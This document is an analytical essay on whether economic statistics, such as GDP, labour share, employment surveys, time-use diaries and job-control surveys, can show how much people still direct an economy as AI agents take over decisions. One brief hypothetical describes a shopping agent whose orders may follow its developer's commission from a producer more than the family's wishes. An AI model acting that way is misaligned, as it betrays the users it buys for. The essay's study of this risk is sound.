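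### What purchases reveal about human wants

GDP was designed to measure production, not control. It grew out of the Great Depression and the Second World War, when governments urgently needed to know how much their economies were producing. According to IZA World of Labor, a reference site on labour economics, GDP does this job well but falls well short as a measure of overall well-being. It can therefore record output correctly whether or not people are directing the economy.

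A more ambitious defence is that output tracks human wants, at least indirectly. Somebody who pays four dollars for a coffee shows that she would rather have it than anything else she could get for the money. Market prices weight each good by what buyers will give up for it. As long as households buy most of what an economy produces, and firms invest mainly to sell to households later, GDP growth usually means more of what people will pay for. Purchases reflect rich people's wishes more than poor people's, and they show only which of the available options someone preferred, but they are still evidence of what people want.

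Like Mises's claim that consumers steer production, the inference depends on the buyer doing the choosing. In Citrini's scenario, AI agents make most of these choices by 2027. They run in the background without waiting for instructions, compare prices for protein bars on five websites, renegotiate subscriptions and look for cheaper insurance every year. Citrini offers no data on real purchases, but its examples show that agents could make spending reflect people's wishes either more or less closely. Many people pay for subscriptions they have forgotten about, and accountants record those payments as consumption although nobody wants the service. An agent that cancels them would lower measured household consumption, but it would follow its owner's wishes more closely than she did herself.

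When an agent does the buying, how much a purchase reveals about what a person wants depends on the instructions they gave. Suppose a woman tells her agent to find the cheapest washing powder that does not irritate her skin. The agent picks the brand, but if she had wanted something else, it would have bought something else. Suppose instead that she tells it to keep the kitchen stocked. Now the agent decides whether the family eats lentils or beef, and her wishes affect the result only if she notices and objects. If the agent's developer also takes a commission from the beef producer, the order may reflect the commission more than what the family wants to eat. Accountants would enter all of these purchases under *C* at the price on the receipt, so the household consumption share could stay at 70% while people chose less and less of what it contained.

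Purchase records are also harder to interpret when a family's shopping agent learns from them. At first the purchases are the family's own. After a few years most of them are the agent's earlier choices, which the family accepted or never looked at, but the agent still treats them as evidence of what the family likes. An economist who studied the receipts would find consistent tastes, perhaps more consistent than most people's, but could not tell from the receipts alone whether they were the family's.

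## What labour share and employment figures reveal

Labour statistics cover what people contribute to an economy, and they may be a better guide to people's influence than household spending, because workers whom firms need can bargain, strike or quit. Workers can have this influence even if they decide nothing in their jobs. Train drivers follow someone else's timetable, but a drivers' strike can bring a city to a halt, so the people who set the pay and the timetable have to consider what drivers want. If trains drove themselves, drivers would lose that influence, and their pay and employment would probably fall at about the same time.

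The labour share roughly measures how much output depends on human work. In a textbook competitive market, firms pay people what their last hour of work adds to output, so a 1% cut in hours reduces output by about 0.6% if the labour share is 60%, and by about 0.45% if it is 45%. Real employers often pay less than the textbook wage, so the labour share would only approximate this dependence even if statisticians could measure it perfectly.

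### How statisticians calculate the labour share

To calculate the labour share, statisticians need to know how much people earn by working. For employees, this means wages plus benefits, which employers report. The self-employed are harder, because a shopkeeper's income is partly pay for her work and partly a return on her shop, and she has no reason to separate them. According to *Estimating the US labor share*, an article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the agency assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees. If *W* is employees' total compensation, *H*ₑ their hours, *H*ₚ the hours of the self-employed and *Y* output, then

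labour share = (*W* + *H*ₚ × *W*/*H*ₑ) / *Y*.

Suppose employees earn $500 billion for 10 billion hours, or $50 an hour, and the self-employed work another 1 billion hours. BLS would credit the self-employed with $50 billion of labour income. If output is $1,000 billion, the labour share is 55%.

The headline US labour share assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly pay as employees, which sometimes gives impossible results. In 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, the estimated pay of the self-employed exceeded their entire income, implying a negative return on their shops and tools. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013) concluded that about a third of the decline in the headline labour share came from this method. The income that statisticians find hardest to classify includes that of people with more say over their work than most, such as a plumber who owns her van and sets her own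 prices.

Pay in shares can also cause the labour share to be understated. An engineer earns her company shares by working, but if they rise in value before she sells them, tax rules may treat the gain as capital income. Marginal Revolution's *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income* (2026) reports Zwick and Zidar's argument that changes in the form of pay, including the use of shares, explain a substantial part of the labour share's decline. Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan found in *Human Capitalists* (2023) that counting pay in shares reduces the decline in manufacturing's labour share by about a third.

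Higher rents can lower the labour share measured across the whole economy even if no firm has replaced a worker, because national accountants count as output an estimate of the rent homeowners would pay for their own homes. The economists Jason Furman and Peter Orszag, quoted by the Cato Institute, attributed the decline to housing and found that the share going to productive capital had been largely stable. Owner-occupied homes cannot explain the fall in the BLS series, which excludes them.

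That series also uses gross output, which includes the cost of replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software. The BLS article recommends subtracting this cost when measuring workers' share of what is available for consumption, and keeping it when comparing pay with productivity. The choice will matter more if firms spend heavily on AI chips that need replacing every few years.

### The record low of 2026

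The US labour share was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The figure covers businesses outside farming, which produce about three-quarters of GDP. The share first fell below 60% in 2005, which is hard to reconcile with the century of stability that Kulveit and colleagues cite in their argument about gradual disempowerment.

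DiSalvo and York (2026) of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, dispute that the record means much in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*. They start from the income of the whole economy. Of every dollar in the second quarter of 2026, employees received 50.4 cents and the self-employed 6.7. Nearly 17 cents covered depreciation, and almost 10 went to taxes on production and corporate income. Profits after tax, interest and rents together made up only about 17 cents. Excluding depreciation and those taxes, employees' share was 68.3%, close to the 69% of the late 1940s but below a peak of about 75% in the 1970s.

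This is a fair correction to headlines saying that nearly half of American income goes to capital. But the same calculation shows that the share clearly going to capital rose from about 13% in the late 1940s to 22.6%. Employees' share returned to its old level only because the share of income going to the self-employed halved, largely as farming declined. DiSalvo and York think most of what the self-employed earn is pay for work. If all of it is, the share of net income that people earned by working fell from about 87% to about 77%.

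Most of the fall in labour's share of income happened before AI could have had much effect. Karabarbounis (2024) found in *Perspectives on the Labor Share* that by 2022, labour's share of US income was already at its lowest since the Great Depression. ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of that year. Gregory Daco, an economist interviewed in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), attributes the productivity gains behind the latest record low to a decade of older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending.

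Economists have several explanations for the longer decline in the labour share. An earlier study of more than 50 countries by Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed about half of it to cheaper investment goods, especially computers. Elsby and colleagues pointed to firms buying labour-intensive parts from abroad. A news report in GDN Online also cites the shrinking reach and power of unions. Where unions weakened, the falling labour share did reflect workers' loss of bargaining power, but that power passed to other people, namely managers and shareholders.

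The labour share also moves too much from quarter to quarter for small effects to be visible. It fell from 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.9% in the second, on first estimates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' September release put the second quarter at 52.8%, which would still be the record low if an annual revision had not raised it. After recent recessions, the labour share has typically dropped by about 1.3 percentage points within three quarters. An analyst looking for AI's effects would need a much larger fall than these, or several years of data.

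### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large the fall might be. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September. The paper models an economy as a large collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. Firms give each task to people or to capital, whichever is cheaper. AI can help a worker do a task faster, or it can do the task outright. When AI does the task outright, the money that paid for the work goes to the owners of capital.

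In the model, AI affects only "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of American workers. Anyone AI displaces has to look for work, mostly in other occupations such as construction or care. The three scenarios start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026 and differ in how far AI spreads by 2030, how much it improves productivity, how often it replaces workers, and how easily they find new jobs.

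| Outcome at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of today's work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
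| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, labour's share of GDP falls from 60% to 45%. AI does 30% of the work previously done by people, and nine-tenths of that without a worker, so 27% of labour's tasks move to capital. Firms used to spend about 16% of GDP on those tasks. AI does them more cheaply, and firms don't buy enough extra work to make up for the lower price, so spending on them falls to about 11% of GDP. Added to the 40% that capital already received, this brings capital's share to 51%. Firms also want more machines than savers will finance at the old rate of return, so the return rises. This raises capital's share to about 55% and leaves labour with 45%.

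Total labour income hardly changes, because the larger economy offsets the fall in labour's share. If GDP would have been 100 without AI, workers would have received 60. With AI, GDP is 132 and workers receive 45% of it, which is also about 60. Capital income rises from 40 to more than 72, so owners of capital receive practically the whole gain.

Total pay remains stable, but much of it shifts between workers. Total pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31% because wages are lower and there are fewer jobs. Pay in other occupations rises by nearly the same amount because their work is still necessary and now relatively scarce. Korinek and colleagues calculate that compensating the cognitive workers would take about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined.

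The result depends on an assumption about how quickly the economy can add capital. If savers supply much less of it, GDP in the extreme scenario rises by 21% instead of 32%, the labour share falls to 41%, and workers receive about 50 instead of 60. The model also leaves out robotics, politics and the slump in demand that Imas's island illustrates, and the scenarios have no probabilities attached. The study also included a survey of 10,980 American adults about what they expected from AI. Their typical answers, fed into the model, gave something close to the substantial scenario.

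Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who co-wrote the paper, says that people "have agency over which future is likely to materialize", according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The model cannot be used to test this claim because the speed of adoption and the rate of automation are assumptions in it. Two countries could follow the extreme path with identical figures even if citizens had voted for rapid automation in one and nobody could stop it in the other.

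### Whether a stable income preserves bargaining power

The economist Alex Tabarrok has built a more optimistic argument on the same arithmetic. Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, asks how far the labour share could fall without making workers as a group poorer than they would have been. If GDP per person would have grown by 2% a year without AI and grows at rate *g* with it, the lowest safe labour share after ten years is

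0.60 × (1.02 / (1 + *g*))¹⁰.

Workers as a group break even at a labour share of about 45% if the economy grows 5% a year, and at 28% if it grows 10%. In his most dramatic case, AI displaces three-quarters of labour income, the labour share falls to 22.9%, and growth reaches 10%. A transfer of 5.3% of GDP would still fully compensate workers as a group. He concludes that one can learn surprisingly little from the labour share about who gains from AI without also knowing how fast the economy is growing.

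In a second post, *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), Tabarrok replies to the warning from Korinek and colleagues that compensation on the scale of their extreme scenario has no precedent. He argues that much of the adjustment can happen without retraining, as accountants retire and young people choose nursing over accounting. He adds that governments can shift taxes from wages to consumption, and that they have found large sums quickly before. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slave owners roughly 5% of GDP when it abolished slavery.

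This argument about income is persuasive if growth is that fast. The precedents are weaker, because one was a single payment and the other lasted a short time, whereas displaced workers might need support every year. Tabarrok does not claim to settle the separate question of bargaining power.

Suppose workers in the extreme scenario went on strike. By the rough measure above, each 1% of hours they withheld would reduce output by about 0.6 units, the same as before. But that loss would come out of a total of 132 instead of 100, and the owners of capital would have nearly twice their former income to live on, so they could hold out longer against workers whose pay had not changed.

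Workers would also fare differently depending on their occupation. Electricians and care workers would earn a third more than without AI and could probably bargain harder than they do today. Among cognitive workers, 18% would be unemployed, and those with jobs would gain little by threatening to resign, because employers could quickly replace them or automate their work. Cognitive occupations include managers, buyers and financial analysts, who make many of an economy's day-to-day decisions. Total labour income could therefore stay constant even if a lot of work shifted away from the people who make the most decisions, and the total alone would not show it.

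Transfers would restore people's incomes but not the influence they had through their work, and would leave them dependent on the state, as Kulveit and colleagues warn. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that the consequences for who has influence over the future would be much the same whether the labour share fell to zero, settled below 5%, or stayed higher only because a few top entertainers earned enormous sums.

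### What employment studies and AI surveys miss

Employment figures might give an earlier warning than income shares, because firms can stop hiring before the national accounts change much. But it is hard to connect a change in employment to AI. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, written for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, reviews the American evidence. The Current Population Survey, the main monthly source, covers more than 65,000 households but has no questions about AI. Researchers therefore give each occupation an exposure score, an estimate of how much of its work AI could do, and compare workers in high- and low-scoring occupations.

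Studies that compare workers by their exposure to AI disagree. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found little difference in employment between more and less exposed workers in 2025. In the same year, Dominski and Lee found that higher exposure went with lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. Gimbel and colleagues looked instead at the mix of occupations, which should change quickly if AI is displacing many workers, and found no significant change.

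AI's effect on young workers is the hardest to judge. Ozimek and Goldschlag reported in 2026 that the job market had weakened for young people both with and without college degrees. This counts against AI as the cause, since graduates do more of the work it affects. The survey is too small to follow a narrow group such as programmers aged 22 to 25. Even a clear pattern would leave the cause uncertain. Lambert and Schindler suggest that working from home, which is common in the same occupations, could be responsible.

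Researchers can also ask firms directly. The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey every two weeks to panels of about 200,000 businesses, of which 10 to 15% reply. Over 95% of firms say AI has not affected how many people they employ, and the rest are split about evenly between increases and decreases. Among firms that use AI, 44% say it helps workers with their tasks, 10% say it replaces tasks, and 11% say it has created new ones. Goldschlag warns that these answers will become less reliable, because a firm that has reorganised itself around AI can no longer tell which changes AI caused.

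Rewording a survey question can change the measured rate of AI use more than a year of real change does. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI "in the production of goods and services" and asked about "any business function" instead. The reported share of firms using AI jumped from 10% to 17%. A more detailed official survey can be two years out of date when its results appear. Workers may also use AI inside other software without knowing it.

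These surveys count AI users but provide little information about how much they use it. In late 2025, 18% of firms used AI, and those firms employed 32% of workers. Korinek and colleagues still assumed that AI was involved in only 10% of the work it could affect, because most users apply it to few tasks. The surveys also don't cover what AI decides. A firm counts as a user whether one employee edits emails with a chatbot or an AI agent sets all its prices. The Census Bureau could ask whether firms let AI approve prices, purchases or job applications without a person's agreement. Adding this question would cost little and give researchers more information about who directs decisions than another estimate of adoption would.

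### When the labour share moves but control does not

Labour share does not reliably show how much control people have over a firm. Suppose a family-owned furniture maker produces output worth $10 million a year and pays its employees $6 million. The family automates the workshop, which cuts the wage bill to $2 million and the labour share from 60% to 20%, but the same people still choose the designs, suppliers and prices. Ten years later, the family hands all those choices to software, and the labour share stays at 20%.

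An insurer that employs 500 people to assess claims could introduce a system that decides every claim and have the assessors click to confirm its decisions. It would then resemble the sign-off economy, even though its payroll, headcount and labour share had stayed the same. If the law required a human signature on every claim, the assessors might even be able to strike effectively, but their bargaining power would come from the statute, which a legislature could quickly repeal.

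A high labour share can also reflect a few very large salaries. BLS counts a chief executive's compensation in the same way as a cleaner's, so, as econjared notes in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the share can rise while most workers fall behind. Separate figures for different pay levels and occupations would show when this happens. They would not show how much the insurer's assessors still decide, because their job titles have not changed. Finding that out requires asking the assessors or watching them work.

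### Who owns capital, and the "AI share of GDP"

As more income goes to capital, it matters more who owns the capital. In the extreme scenario, capital receives 55% of GDP. If every citizen owned an equal part of the capital, a falling labour share would make nobody poor, and citizens together would have the legal right to appoint and dismiss the directors of every company. If a thousand families owned nearly all of it, the labour share would be the same, but those families would have that right.

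The Cato Institute's *Capitalists of the World Aren't Uniting Against Workers* cites a Gallup poll in which about 62% of American workers own shares, and argues that a falling labour share therefore doesn't set capitalists against workers. But the poll figure doesn't show how much workers own or how much control their shares give them. In a company with 1,000 shares, 62 employees might own one each and the founder the other 938. The employees would gain a little from higher profits but could never outvote her. Many people also own shares through pension funds, whose managers usually do the voting.

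A better measure would give, for each company, the share of votes that the largest owners control, and count separately the votes that fund managers or software cast on other people's behalf. Used alongside the labour share, it would show whether formal authority was spreading or concentrating as income moved to capital. It would still describe only formal authority, which the furniture family kept by owning every share even after they had stopped deciding anything.

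Kulveit and colleagues call for an "AI share of GDP", measured separately from the shares of labour and other capital, which would be a more direct indicator. The income that AI generates is currently spread across the national accounts, in the profits of chip makers, the sales of software companies and the margins of firms that use their products. Korinek and colleagues also do not separate it, since their model has only one kind of capital and treats data centres and warehouses alike. A new US survey question about what firms spend on AI should help, though it will miss systems that firms build for themselves.

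A figure for AI's share of GDP would show how much of the economy's income depends on AI, but not who was in control, because the income still belongs to the people and companies that own the systems. The share could also fall while AI was doing more. In the extreme scenario, the tasks that AI performs without a worker used to account for 16% of GDP and now account for about 12%. If the cost of doing them fell by a further 55% and nothing else changed, their share would drop to about 8%. Prices reflect what a piece of work costs, which may have little to do with how much depends on it. For example, a system that chose the sites of a country's next twenty power stations might cost a few thousand dollars to run.

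## What time-use diaries and surveys of job control show

In time-use diaries, people record what they did during the day and for how long. In surveys of working conditions, they report how much say they had in what they did. Insurance claims assessors' answers, for example, could reveal a lot about whether they still decide claims or only confirm what software has decided, which an insurer's payroll can't show.

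### How the American Time Use Survey works

The US Census Bureau has run the American Time Use Survey for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) since 2003. The sample comes from households that have just finished their eighth and last interview for the Current Population Survey, with one person aged 15 or over chosen from each. An interviewer phones that person on a pre-assigned day of the week and asks about everything they did from 4 a.m. the day before to 4 a.m. that morning. For most activities, the interviewer also asks how long it lasted, where it happened and who else was there. Coders then give each activity a six-digit code from a list with 17 major categories. Cleaning a kitchen, for example, is 020101 (household activities, housework, interior cleaning).

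When people do two things at once, the American Time Use Survey counts only the main activity, unless the other is childcare. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement B_ATUS (1220-0175)*, interviewers used to note other activities when people volunteered them, but stopped in 2012 because the notes were of little value.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) found that, on days they worked in 2025, full-time employees averaged 8.1 hours of work and 35% of all employed people did at least some of their work at home. Averaged over the whole population and all seven days of the week, people worked 3 hours a day and had 5.2 hours of leisure, half of it spent watching television. Socialising fell from 41 minutes a day in 2015 to 35 in 2025, while games and leisure computer use rose from 25 minutes to 37. These changes are slow, and they don't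 look like signs that machines have taken over the work.

The survey has become harder to run. A field test in 2001 reached 69% of the people it aimed for, but the average response rate in 2021–23 was 35.7%. In 2025 interviewers completed about 6,100 diaries, compared with a typical 11,200 a year over the survey's history. Studies of non-response have mostly found that it distorts the averages only slightly. Volunteering is an exception that matters for human agency. The survey overestimates it because people who volunteer are more likely to take part. People with weak ties to their communities are harder to reach.

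The 2025 figures also include no diaries for 30 September to 11 November, because the federal government shut down that autumn. Statisticians gave extra weight to diaries from the following seven weeks to represent the whole quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Federal Government Shutdown* notice says that nobody can quantify the effect on the estimates. Any small shift in working hours between 2024 and 2025 is therefore probably unreliable.

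### AI exposure and longer workdays

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses two decades of time-use diaries and finds that AI has lengthened the working day, although many people expected AI to shorten it.

One study used a language model to score how closely the descriptions of about 9,000 highly cited AI patents matched the tasks of each occupation. An occupation's exposure to AI was the sum of its scores over the previous five years. The researchers then linked these scores to the time-use diaries of 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023, excluding the technology industry. An increase in exposure from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week. When they compared each occupation only with itself over time, the difference was about half as large.

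They also used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a natural experiment, comparing how hours changed between 2022 and 2023 in occupations with more and less exposure to generative AI. The same move up the ranking was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure. In the data covering a longer period, most of the lost leisure was time spent relaxing, socialising and travelling, while screen time held steady. People in exposed occupations spent, if anything, slightly more time on civic activity.

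Jiang and colleagues explain the longer days partly by productivity, since an hour of work is worth more when AI helps with it. They also point to employers' power over workers, because hours grew more in jobs where AI made remote monitoring easier and in areas where a few employers dominated hiring. If that is right, people in these jobs work more because they have less say over their hours. Employment statistics would still record this as increased human participation.

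The ChatGPT estimate is hard to take at face value. The average person in the sample worked 35 hours a week, so an extra 3.75 hours would lengthen the working week by more than a tenth within a year of the product's release. Survey evidence from late 2024 suggests that AI was then assisting only about 4% of work hours. Workers in exposed occupations surely used it more than others, but the extra hours would still be large compared with the time they spent using it. Other things also changed for office workers in 2023, including how often employers wanted them in the office. Controls for industry and state can't account for a change that affected office staff in every industry but not warehouse staff.

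A more basic limit is that the diaries don't record whether anyone used AI.

### Hours that AI assists and hours it saves

Economists have run the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, since 2020, and they added questions about generative AI use in August 2024. Each recent round has had about 5,000 respondents. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the main series. The share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%.

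To estimate time saved, the survey asks people who used AI for their job last week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Everyone else counts as saving nothing. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* reports that, on this measure, AI saved 1.4% of all work hours at the end of 2024 and 2.2% by the second quarter of 2026. In a workforce averaging 40 hours a week, the 2026 figure would mean 52 minutes saved per person, from about two and a half hours of AI-assisted work.

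These figures are rough because people are guessing how long their week's work would have taken without the technology. They also don't show whether the worker or the employer gained the 52 minutes. A designer might go home early, take on a project she has wanted to do for years, or find that her manager has raised her quota. The survey would record the same saving in all three cases, but only the first two give her more control over her time.

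*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) measures AI use task by task. Workers saw a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from a government database, and reported which ones they did and which ones AI helped with. Four pooled survey rounds, from August 2025 to May 2026, covered nearly 14,000 workers. The paper describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used generative AI. But among the people who did a given task, the share who used AI for it was at most 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information, and it was zero for several tasks, such as driving trucks and preparing patient treatment areas.

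The differences between occupations bear more directly on who directs the economy. About 80% of chief executives and of personal financial advisers used generative AI at work, compared with under 8% of receptionists. Several widely used exposure scores explained only between 5% and 53% of this variation, which is a further reason to be careful with studies that rely on exposure. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores predicted. Where people used it more than predicted, they tended to have a lot of autonomy in their jobs.

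So far, many of the people who use AI most at work make decisions that direct other people's work. That may be reassuring, since they chose to use it and can stop. It also means AI advice may be reaching important decisions early, although this survey, like the business surveys, does not separate important uses from trivial ones. Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound because people report only the AI they notice.

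### What people ask AI about at home

People make most of their choices about consumption outside paid work, where official statistics are sparse. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) sorts conversations with Google's AI products into the time-use survey's categories. The researchers work for Google, the conversations come from two weeks in April 2026, and Google's models did much of the sorting. The data exclude people who use only other companies' AI products or no AI.

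More than 86% of the conversations in the consumer products were about something other than work. They touched on activities that fill about 98% of Americans' waking time. That figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent with AI. If a few people ask which film to watch, all the hours that Americans spend watching films and television count as covered.

Government services and civic obligations made up almost twenty times as large a share of US conversations as of Americans' time. The share was more than seven times as large for professional and personal care services and nearly three times as large for shopping, but only about one-eighteenth as large for eating and drinking. When people asked about housework, they asked mostly about planning (comparing products, budgeting and drawing up grocery lists), and they still did the cooking and cleaning themselves.

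According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the average American spends about 10 minutes a day on household management, compared with 43 on preparing food and cleaning up and 34 on housework. If a family handed all its planning to an AI system, its time diary might change by only a few minutes a day, even though the system would now choose what the family ate and which insurance it bought. Time spent is a poor measure of who directs a household because many decisions take very little time.

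The conversations cannot show whether people are handing over these choices. Someone who asks an AI system how to appeal a parking fine may be exercising more control over her life than before, especially if she could not have afforded a lawyer. In a comment published with the Google study, the economist Diane Coyle points out that technology can make an activity faster or better, and that statistical agencies collect far less information on unpaid activities than on paid ones.

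### The AI questions planned for 2027

BLS plans to collect some of the missing data by adding AI questions to its time-use survey for two years from January 2027. In July 2026 it invited comments on the questions, with a deadline of 8 September, according to the Federal Register (2026). FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reported that the agency still needed clearance from the Office of Management and Budget.

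The questions would establish whether people have used AI tools and for which tasks, how use differs between demographic and occupational groups, and how it relates to time spent on work, education, housework and leisure. According to the official notice, quoted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026), no existing federal survey links AI use to a detailed record of people's activities. With such data, Jiang and colleagues could compare the workdays of people who use AI with those of people in the same occupation who don't.

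Two years of diaries would be enough to compare managers with manual workers, but not to follow a single occupation such as insurance assessors. Half of the diaries cover weekends, when only about a fifth of people do any paid work, so a year's 6,100 diaries contain little more than 2,000 working days. Over two years, that comes to about five working days for each of the 800 or so occupations in the government's task database.

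The announced aims do not include recording who made the decision. A woman who asks an AI system to list three mortgages and picks one herself has used AI for a financial task, and so has a woman who tells it to choose a mortgage and sign her up. A diary also covers only what the person was doing, so even an accurate one would omit an AI agent switching someone's electricity supplier while they slept.

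### Two jobs with the same diary entry

Suppose a claims officer works 40 hours a week and decides 200 claims, which gives her 12 minutes to read each file, make a decision and write to the customer. Her employer then brings in an AI system that proposes a decision on every claim, and she approves 20,000 a week. She still works 40 hours, but now has 7.2 seconds for each claim.

If an interviewer phones her the next day, she will report eight hours of work in both cases, and the coder will enter the same six-digit code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics tells coders to put most things that people do as part of a job into a single category for work. That category has separate codes for eating, exercising (such as playing golf with a client) and passing through security as part of a job, but no codes that distinguish deciding a claim from clicking to approve one.

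A few extra codes could separate the two jobs. *Deciding* would cover time spent making a choice the person could have made differently, including time spent understanding it. *Checking* would cover examining a proposal from someone or something else, with a real possibility of rejecting it. *Carrying out* would cover putting a decision into effect, whoever made it, and *waiting* would cover standing by for a person or system. The table shows how the officer's week might divide if each claim in her old job took six minutes of deciding, five of paperwork and one of waiting for records to load. In the new job, each claim takes 5.4 seconds of clicking and 1.8 seconds of waiting for the next screen.

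| Code | Deciding 200 claims | Approving 20,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | 20 hours | 0 |
| Checking | 0 | 0 |
| Carrying out | 16 hours 40 minutes | 30 hours |
| Waiting | 3 hours 20 minutes | 10 hours |
| Total in today's diary | 40 hours | 40 hours |

The zero for checking in the second column would be the hardest entry to get right, because the officer would probably say she spent the day reviewing claims, and a coder would believe her. Interviewers would have to ask how many cases she dealt with and how many she changed or sent back. In this example the number of cases would be enough, since nobody can read an insurance claim in seven seconds. If she spent two minutes on each claim, an employer would have to test whether she was catching mistakes.

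The time-use survey already records responsibility as well as activity. It asks parents when they had a child under 13 "in your care" while they were doing something else. After testing, its designers chose that phrase to mean that the parent was responsible for the child and mindful of them. In 2025, adults living with children under 13 averaged 5.1 hours a day of such care. Someone who leaves AI agents running while she cooks is in a similar position, and an interviewer could ask whether she had any systems running for her at the time and whether she was checking on them. The answers would be approximate. In tests, BLS found that people could not give times for other things they were doing in the background, and people soon tire of being asked after every activity.

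Even perfect codes would measure how long people spend on decisions, not how much those decisions matter. A board can close a factory in an afternoon, while a shop assistant may spend all week deciding how to arrange a window. The codes would be most useful for following one occupation over time, to see whether assessors or loan officers, for example, are spending less of their week making decisions.

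### Asking workers how much they decide

Some surveys ask people directly instead of having them keep a diary. Since 1992, the UK Skills and Employment Survey has asked workers the same four questions: how much influence they personally have over how hard they work, what tasks they do, how they do them, and the quality standards they work to. They can answer "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much" or "none at all".

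British workers' control over how they do their tasks has declined, and the decline began long before generative AI. *Skills at Work, 1986 to 2006* (Felstead, Gallie and colleagues, 2007) reported that the share of workers with a great deal of influence over how they did their tasks fell from 57% in 1992 to 43% in 2001, and was still 43% in 2006. By the 2024 survey, it was only about a third. In the early part of this period, workers lost discretion even as their jobs demanded more skill. Much of that discretion probably went to managers, through targets, audits and standard procedures. A fall in task discretion therefore shows that workers decide less, but not whether another person or a machine now decides instead.

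The European Working Conditions Survey, which the EU agency Eurofound has run since the early 1990s, comes closer to separating the two. Eurofound asks workers whether they can choose or change the order of their tasks, their methods and their speed of work. In 2015, about seven in ten workers in the EU said yes to each, about the same share as ten years earlier. Eurofound also asks what sets their pace, with options including customers, colleagues, a boss, numerical targets and the automatic speed of a machine. In 2015, just under a fifth named a machine. Eurofound wrote that option with assembly lines in mind, but an officer whose next claim appears every 7.2 seconds could choose it too. Eurofound could add a question about whether software assigns or decides her work. The 2021 results are harder to compare with earlier ones because Eurofound switched from home visits to telephone interviews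 during the pandemic.

Surveys of job control cover only people who have jobs, so job losses can look like a gain in workers' control. Suppose 40 out of 100 workers have a lot of discretion, and AI then replaces 30 of the other 60. The share of workers with a lot of discretion rises from 40% to 57%, although no one has gained any. Counting workers with a lot of discretion as a share of all adults would avoid this mistake.

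Control over one's own work is also narrower than control over the economy's direction. A potter who sells to tourists may control every detail of her day without affecting anything beyond it, while a civil servant who follows strict procedures may shape a country's energy supply. Neither survey measures the effects of people's decisions.

### A tested way of asking who decides

Development researchers have worked longer than most on how to ask people who makes decisions. The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index, launched in 2012 by the US Agency for International Development, the International Food Policy Research Institute and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, measures how much say women have on farms and in farming households.

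Interviewers ask who normally decides specific matters, such as which crops to grow, whether to sell a goat, and how to spend the income. They also ask how far the woman feels she could make each decision herself if she wanted to. The second question distinguishes a woman who leaves the cattle to her husband but could overrule him from one who could not. Interviewers also take a 24-hour time diary, and a woman who worked more than 10.5 hours in the day counts as overburdened.

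The original index has ten indicators in five areas: production, resources, income, leadership and time. A woman counts as empowered if she reaches the threshold on at least 80% of them, by weight. In the pilot in south-western Bangladesh, 39% of women did, and the other 61% reached the threshold on 58.4% of the indicators on average. The main score is the first share plus partial credit for everyone else:

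0.39 + 0.61 × 0.584 = 0.746.

This makes up nine-tenths of the index, and the remaining tenth compares each woman with the main man in her household. The overall score was about 0.76.

The method would transfer fairly well to decisions that people share with AI. An interviewer could name ten matters from home and work, such as the weekly shop, the family's savings, the choice of a supplier, or a colleague's shift. For each one, the interviewer would ask who or what usually settles it, and whether the person could settle it differently if they wanted to. The second question is close to the definition of direction used earlier. Researchers could publish the results for each item separately, which would partly answer Hayek's objection to adding up decisions that differ in importance. To combine the items into a single score, they would have to decide how much each one counts, such as the weekly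 shop relative to the family's savings.

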